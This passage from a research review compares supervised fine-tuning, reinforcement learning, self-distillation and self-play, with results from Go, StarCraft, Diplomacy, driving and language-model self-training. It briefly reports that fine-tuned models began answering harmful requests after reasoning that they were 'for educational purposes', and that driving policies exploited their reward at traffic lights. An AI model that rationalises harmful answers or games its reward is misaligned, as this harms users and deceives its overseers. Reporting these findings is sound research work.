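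How much demonstrations differ from a model's own outputs depends partly on their source. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model learned from a larger Qwen model's solutions. The Gemma model lost skill on a much broader range of tasks than the Qwen model, which beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond.

### How fresh the model's own data must be

*Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), first appeared a month after *RL's Razor* and reached a similar conclusion. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, first on the new task and then averaged over the other tasks. The SFT demonstrations came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

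| New task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Removing GRPO's usual KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL method without GRPO's advantage estimates learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore agree that RL forgets little mainly because it trains on the model's own data.

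A follow-up experiment tested how recent the model's own answers have to be. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched the accuracy of SFT on demonstrations with little or no forgetting. Approximately on-policy data was therefore enough, and producing it takes less compute than generating new answers at every step.

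Training on the model's older answers may have failed because there were so few of them. The model had written at most five correct solutions per question, each hundreds of tokens long, and repeated training on those few texts can make their exact wording far too likely. The measured divergences fit this explanation. On instruction following, a small Llama model moved 52 nats from its starting point when trained on its old answers and 2.6 nats with GRPO. In the three-answer example, a single batch of the model's own answers does lead to the nearest policy, but that example assumes the model learns the proportions of A and B.

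The two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks. A small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after a shift of 3 nats on general knowledge, whereas the small Llama model lost nothing after GRPO moved it 71 nats on arithmetic puzzles. No single KL value is therefore safe for every task. KL divergence may still predict forgetting closely within one task, because these comparisons mix tasks with very different typical divergences.

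### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Researchers also disagree about whether a new skill carries over to changed conditions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule. In a navigation task, the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". The table shows the percentage of games won or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

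| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL started from a model that had already been through some SFT, which stabilised the format of its answers. The results therefore favour following SFT with RL over doing more SFT, but they don't show that RL can work without demonstrations.

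Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to prompts that never varied. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A Qwen model trained on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when the prompt renamed them. When the prompt gave new names but the game still accepted the old ones, the model succeeded 93 per cent of the time. It could still play, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they had never changed during training.

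Training with random names for the moves raised its success under new names to between 84 and 92 per cent. Adding worked reasoning raised it to at least 97 per cent, compared with 55 to 76 per cent for RL. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, this combination solved 40 per cent and RL solved 10 per cent. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that had learned these tasks by RL.

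Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL typically trains on more data than SFT, with eight attempts per problem rather than one solution. After training on mathematics, SFT transferred to other kinds of reasoning about as well as RL when both used 138,000 solutions, even though 98,000 of SFT's solutions had wrong final answers. SFT on a mixture of solutions did better than RL, but 90 per cent of the mixture came from the RL-trained model. This is a good way to pass on what RL has found, but it requires running RL first.

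*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for SFT, because its students needed no RL of their own. Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 correct, long-form mathematical solutions written by a larger model. Some scores outside mathematics fell after one pass through the data but had risen above their starting point after eight. The programming score went from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent overall, and the GPQA-Diamond score from 44.1 to 63.3. Data quality also mattered a lot, as training on a set of poorer solutions cut the programming score to 20.4 per cent.

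SFT can therefore generalise, given varied prompts, good solutions and enough training. This is consistent with the forgetting results, since a model can gain skills that transfer and still lose others. Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had few trained behaviours to lose, and even these became more likely to answer harmful requests. Some first generated a justification in their reasoning, such as that the request was "for educational purposes", and then answered.

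### Letting the model teach itself from a demonstration

A demonstration can also guide a model without being the text it copies. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, present a method called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). It works like distillation from a separate teacher, except that the teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt:

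1. The trainer takes a question and a demonstration of a good answer.
2. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer.
3. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the demonstration and a request for an answer of its own. The teacher's probabilities serve as feedback on each token of the student's answer.
4. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, as a moving average.

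This depends on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use examples in its prompt without further training. In a test on tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right tool call 42 per cent of the time without a demonstration and every time with one. The researchers found sound reasoning in all 50 of the answers they read. With the demonstration, the model was 0.68 nats from its normal behaviour, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. The model with the demonstration, which acts as the teacher, was therefore better than the student and still close to it.

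Models trained with SDFT learned new skills better than those trained with SFT and largely kept their old ones. When one model was trained on three skills in turn, SFT damaged each skill as soon as training on the next began, while SDFT preserved all three. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It correctly answered 98 per cent of indirect questions about them with SDFT and 80 per cent with SFT.

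SDFT also helps when demonstrations leave out the reasoning. On medical questions with short answers, SFT cut a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and made its answers much shorter. Training the same model with SDFT instead raised its accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

Small models benefit less from SDFT because they make less use of the demonstration. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, but four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…", although they had been given no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly prevented this.

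*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids generating rollouts by computing the teacher's probabilities on the demonstration's answer, but the student then no longer trains on states it reaches itself. In the tool-use test, training on text from the SDFT teacher worked less well than training on the student's answers.

### Problems with self-distillation

Later tests of related methods are less encouraging. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) examines SDPO, in which the teacher's prompt contains feedback instead of a demonstration. A model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO had raised its score on AIME problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. By the end, that score had fallen to 34.4, and its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9 per cent, from 48.9 before training. GRPO finished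 above the starting model in every category.

That version of SDPO used a fixed teacher. When the teacher instead moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task. A teacher that changes quickly can pick up the student's errors and teach them back to it. In mathematics training, updating the teacher only every ten steps avoided most of the damage. SDFT also uses a moving teacher, so it could have the same problem. On-policy data isn't enough to prevent forgetting if the feedback on it is unreliable.

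Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, question whether students learn from the content of the teacher's prompt. In one experiment, the teacher saw only a final answer to each mathematics problem, either correct or wrong. A small Qwen student improved from 34.0 to 39.9 per cent with correct answers and to 42.2 per cent with wrong ones, so the gains can't have come from the answers being right. An OLMo student got worse with both. Longer training generally reduced accuracy, and a model fresh from SFT fell from 34.7 to 2.0 per cent.

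These experiments didn't use SDFT or measure the loss of other skills. Many of the models were already good at mathematics, whereas the model in the tool-use test failed most tasks without a demonstration. A trainer can check whether a demonstration helps the teacher by comparing its performance with the right demonstration, one from an unrelated problem, and none. If the right one doesn't clearly help, the student has little to learn from the teacher. The check should cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model can copy the answer from its prompt.

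### When staying close is a disadvantage

Staying close to the starting model is useful only if that model's behaviour is worth keeping. Suppose answer A in the earlier example is correct but rude, and B is correct and polite. If the verifier checks only correctness, training on the model's own answers leaves it rude at least 90 per cent of the time. Demonstrations of B would change that by deliberately moving the model further from where it started.

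The experiments show this drawback too. In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT improved instruction following in both larger models by about seven percentage points more than GRPO did, though it also caused more forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, even RL caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far enough from the old. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

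KL divergence does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it helps to list before training which behaviours should change and which should stay, and to prepare tests for both. If the change is large enough to need SFT before RL, the tests of old skills should begin during SFT, since most of the forgetting is likely to happen then.

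## When self-play can replace human examples

In self-play, a learner practises with or against copies of itself, so it can gather experience without an expert. Programs trained this way, without any human games, have become better at Go than any person. Self-play works less well when success depends on how people behave, because the copies can settle on habits that no person shares.

### Go with and without human games

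*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at the board game Go without a handicap. Its training began with behaviour cloning on 30 million positions from an online Go server, after which the network predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then trained by reinforcement learning against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ended up winning over 80 per cent of its games against the network trained only on human moves.

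AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. It used the network cloned from human play to propose moves for the search, which worked better than using the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo judged who was winning with a network trained on the self-play policy's games, which worked better than one based on the cloned policy.

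In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, only on games it played against itself, starting from a network with random weights.

### How search produces better targets

If a learner simply cloned its own games, it would on average learn nothing new. AlphaGo Zero improved because it trained on the results of its search instead of its first impressions. Each round goes as follows:

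1. In each position, the software runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a path through possible moves, always taking the move with the highest sum Q + U.
2. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers promising and the search has rarely tried.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there and which moves look promising. The software uses this estimate to update Q for every move on the path.
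4. The program then plays one of the moves that the simulations chose most often.
5. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.

The bonus is

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √( Σ N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) ),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N counts how often the simulations have chosen a move, the sum runs over all moves b in that position, and c is a constant. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the training loss for one position is

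(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

where z is the game's result, v the network's prediction of it, p(a) the network's probability for move a, and π(a) the probability based on the search's counts.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 60 per cent and a sacrifice 10 per cent. In the simulations, the quiet move loses a group of stones several turns later and the sacrifice wins. By the end of the search, 1,200 simulations have started with the sacrifice, 240 with the quiet move and 160 with other moves, so the training target is 75 per cent for the sacrifice and 15 per cent for the quiet move. Once the network has learned to favour the sacrifice without search, later searches can use their simulations to look further ahead.

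The search acts as the expert in DAgger, labeling the positions the learner reaches, but unlike a fixed expert, it improves as the learner does. In the final tests, the search was still a much stronger player than the network it was training. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

To measure the value of human data, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict moves in human games. It predicted 54.3 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-play network after three days. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of skill for a learner that may overtake them.

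The human-trained network had learned from amateur games, so the comparison may understate how much a network could learn from professional games. But other results also favour self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and relied on hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not account for the whole margin.

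Human examples gave the second network a better start. AlphaGo Zero also took a long time to learn the "ladder", a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known.

### What made Go suitable

Go has exact rules, so the search can always compute the position a move leads to. A robot handling laundry has no equivalent rules, so its search would be only as good as its predictions of how cloth folds.

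The result of a game is certain, but in Go this depends on the scoring rule. People usually stop playing once they agree on who owns which territory, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a rule that gives every final board a definite winner.

In a balanced game between two players with directly opposed interests, a player with the best possible strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is why self-play can succeed in chess, Go and poker without any human data. The learner doesn't need to know how people play, because their mistakes can only help it.

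Finally, a computer can play as many games as the trainer can pay for. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. Having more games can reduce overfitting, as the first AlphaGo had already shown. When its value network trained on whole human games, it memorised their results, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

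Self-play games are easier to produce than human ones, but they can still require a lot of computation. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), DeepMind's main reported run took about 41 years of processing time on its specialised chips. The computation required has since fallen. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) reached roughly the level of the original AlphaGo in five months with seven graphics processors. They used no search during training, so search isn't essential for learning Go from scratch, although AlphaGo Zero reached a much higher level with it.

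### Why StarCraft still needed human games

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It has exact rules, a clear winner and players with opposed interests, and a computer can play it against itself. Even so, DeepMind's AlphaStar depended on human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each step offers about 10²⁶ possible actions and that a game takes thousands of actions.

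Suppose a learner has become good at fighting with ground troops. Aircraft might work better, but only after a long series of correct decisions about what to build and how to use it. A learner that builds a few aircraft and uses them badly will lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build them again. This is a form of the problem of rare success, and human games help by showing complete strategies.

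AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. That alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for moving away from the imitation policy and sometimes gave it extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. The table shows ratings from a smaller experiment that added these uses of human data one at a time.

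| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

In StarCraft, a learner trained without human data did worse than the built-in "very easy" computer opponent, which had a rating of 418. When the learner started from a policy cloned from human games, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to that policy's rating. Penalizing departures from the cloned policy added another 380, probably because it kept the learner from abandoning strategies it hadn't yet mastered. The experiment covered one map and limited training, so it doesn't prove that StarCraft can never be learned through self-play alone.

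StarCraft strategies can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A learner that plays only its latest copy may go round the cycle without improving. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of nearly 900 saved players, including some that specialised in finding weaknesses in the main ones.

### How copies settle on the wrong convention

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow lane, and each pulls over to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise, they block each other and earn 0. A learner that pulls left with probability q, paired with a copy of itself, earns q on average by pulling left and 1 − q by pulling right. If q starts at 0.51, left is slightly better, so training raises q, which makes left better still, until the learner always pulls left. If q starts at 0.49, it ends up always pulling right.

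In self-play, copies of the learner earn full reward whether they all pull over to the left or all pull over to the right. But if local people always pull over to the right, a learner that goes left will block every one of them. More self-play can't correct this, because the learner already earns the maximum reward. If a task involved ten such conventions and chance decided each one separately, only about one training run in 1,000 would match people on all ten.

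A partner's mistakes also lower a program's score, unlike an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the program picks a branch where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a branch that should earn both players 8, but they get 1, the worst possible result, because its partner makes a mistake.

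The researchers tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for 20 points. In each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people. They trained one model to imitate the players in half of the recordings and used it as a simulated partner for training. They trained a second model on the other half and used it as a partner for testing. One agent practised with copies of itself, another with a varied population of agents, and a third mainly with the simulated training partner.

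The third agent used the demonstrations to learn what a partner would do, and learned its own responses through reinforcement learning. The two agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even a plain imitator when paired with the test partner. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, it moved as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in the same direction, and kept colliding with partners who didn't.

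A test with 60 people gave a similar but weaker result. The agent trained with the simulated person scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The difference was probably smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits, which the simulated partner couldn't do.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might have benefited because its partner was unpredictable, not because the partner resembled people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives this idea some support. One agent, trained to cope with deliberately different conventions, played with 25 people in one of these kitchens. On average, the pairs scored higher than people did with an expert human partner. Practising many conventions may therefore work as well as learning the human one in a small kitchen, but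 a language has far too many possible conventions for this approach.

### Anchoring self-play to human behaviour

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can hardly make progress without supporting each other's moves. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to read each other's intentions from the moves themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents for this version by self-play with the objective

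u(π, others) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected reward, π the player's policy, τ a policy cloned from human games, and λ the strength of the penalty. Trainers use the same kind of penalty to stop language models from gaming a reward. Here, its purpose is to choose between conventions that the reward can't tell apart.

In the lane example, suppose people go right 95 per cent of the time and λ is 0.1. In each round, the learner adopts the policy that maximises this objective against a copy of its current policy. The new policy chooses each side with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ). If the learner starts by choosing each side half the time, both sides earn 0.5, so its next policy matches the human policy and goes right 95 per cent of the time. After that, it goes right almost always. It settles on the left only if it starts by choosing left more than about 69 per cent of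 the time. With λ = 0.5, it ends up on the right from any starting point.

Training for the Diplomacy agents assumed that players differ in λ, with high-λ players staying close to human habits and low-λ players mostly pursuing their own interests. In real games, the agents used a low λ for themselves, so they could predict human-like play from others without copying people's weaker moves.

The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14 per cent.

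| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% |
| BRBot | learned the best response to the cloned human policy | 23% |
| DORA | self-play without human data | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. The two Diplodocus agents clearly outperformed DORA, but the tournament doesn't prove that they were better than BRBot or the best human players. The gaps between the agents were clearer in a larger set of games against other programs, where the Diplodocus agents scored 29 and 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13.

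DORA's poor result probably comes from the need to cooperate, since its method had earlier produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Starting self-play from the cloned human policy, but with no penalty, didn't solve the problem. The resulting agent scored only 15 per cent against the other programs, and its moves became less human as training went on.

### Driving with and without human data

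Driving has elements of both kinds of game. Avoiding crashes is a clear goal, but drivers also have to predict who will give way. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have come in games close to zero-sum, which driving probably isn't.

The strongest case for training without human driving data is Gigaflow, a system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. Its simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians learned together on synthetic maps. Yin et al. (2026) cite it in *Pictura* as evidence that robust driving can emerge from self-play at a large enough scale.

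Gigaflow still depended on human knowledge of driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that it needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated world to produce natural driving. If a car is rewarded only for reaching its destination safely, it may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

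Demonstrations can supply these conventions instead. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned 30 minutes of recorded driving and used the result as an anchor. Their training loss was

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(τ ‖ π),

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and τ the cloned policy. The simulator measures the divergence in situations that the learner itself reaches, so the cloned policy advises it much as the expert does in DAgger. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplomacy and mainly penalises the learner for dropping actions that people take.

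The table gives percentages for 10,000 new traffic scenes. "Copies" means that the same policy drove every vehicle, and "recordings" means that the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving.

| Policy | Reached goal, copies | Collided, copies | Reached goal, recordings | Collided, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 49.2 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Self-play | 85.7 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 27.3 |
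| Anchored self-play | 86.7 | 6.4 | 76.3 | 14.7 |

Anchoring the learner to the cloned policy made only a modest difference when the learner acted among copies of itself, but it almost halved collisions among recorded people. The cloned policy collided with recorded people about as often as the anchored learner did but reached its goal much less often, so the learner had gained the cloned policy's compatibility with people without its lack of skill.

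The follow-up by Cornelisse and colleagues used a faster simulator and about 63 years of simulated driving. It counted only collisions that the tested car caused, because a recorded driver can't brake and may run into the tested car from behind. The imitation method in the last row also had some further training on its own simulated driving.

| Training | Human driving used | Caused a collision | Left the road | Share of the route covered |
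|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 88.5% |

Anchoring the car to thirty minutes of human driving cut collisions by two thirds, but the car also left the road more often, which cancelled part of the benefit. The stronger argument for the anchor is that the remaining collisions were milder. The share of collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3 per cent to 2.0 per cent. The anchored car also drove less hurriedly, averaging 64 steps per trip instead of 38.

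The figure of thirty minutes somewhat understates the human contribution, because training also used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic. The tests used recordings and simple rule-based drivers instead of people who react. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases.

Researchers still disagree about whether to anchor self-play to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) goes beyond 30 minutes of data by using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation ties a policy to recorded driving and stops it from exploring further. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists without demonstrations, giving each group its own way of moving and its own rewards.

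*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which tried to build on Gigaflow's ideas, shows what can go wrong without human data. Its policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. But they performed less well than Gigaflow, ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. More training among equally cooperative copies of the same policy might not correct the last fault. Better rewards could correct the behaviour at stop signs and traffic lights, but it is hard to specify how much cooperation to expect from unfamiliar drivers.

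Self-play can also provide the expert for DAgger. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines the two to train a policy that drives from images, using far fewer samples than reinforcement learning directly from pixels.

### Language models that set their own tasks

Self-play for language models rarely involves a game with a winner. In SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model learns to prefer demonstrations to its own answers:

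1. The current model writes an answer y′ to each prompt in a set of demonstrations.
2. Training compares y′ with the demonstrated answer y and raises the probability of y relative to y′.
3. The improved model writes the answers for the next round.

The loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−λg)), where λ is a constant and

g = log( π(y) / π_old(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_old(y′) ).

At the start of a round, the new model π equals the old one, so g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the demonstration and halves that of the model's own answer, then with λ = 1, g rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, favoring one over the other no longer lowers the average loss, so learning stops.

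The demonstrations are SPIN's only external training signal. SPIN can make fuller use of them than one round of supervised fine-tuning, but it cannot detect when a different answer would have been better than the demonstrated one. In this respect, it is closer to behavioral cloning than to AlphaGo Zero.

Newer systems let the model invent tasks as well as solve them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, one model writes small Python programs and then answers questions about them, such as what a program returns for a given input. The Python interpreter provides an outside check by running the program to get the right answer. The model's reward for setting a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, a task solved in one attempt out of four earns 0.75. The zero reward discourages tasks from which the solver would learn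 nothing.

Programs, like Go, have exact rules and definite results. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) extends self-play to real software. A model introduces a bug into an existing project and then learns to repair it, and tests show whether the repair works. Humans wrote the projects, which keeps the invented tasks close to real ones.

For questions about the world, the check has to come from outside the model. In *SPICE* (2025), one role writes a question and answer based on a document, and the other has to answer without seeing it. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question-setter and a solver that can consult a search engine. Both systems get their facts from outside text, though the question-setter can still misread it.

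These systems avoid human examples only in their later training. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, but a language model has already learned language, mathematical notation and programming from human text, so it starts with many of the conventions that self-play would be unlikely to find. Long self-play could still weaken those conventions, as it did in the Diplomacy agent that started from human play but had no anchor to keep it close to that play.

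*R-Zero* (2025) has the weakest check. One copy of the model invents mathematics problems, and another trains on its own most common answer to each. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the second copy's attempts agree, which leads it towards problems where the most common answer is less reliable. Over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.
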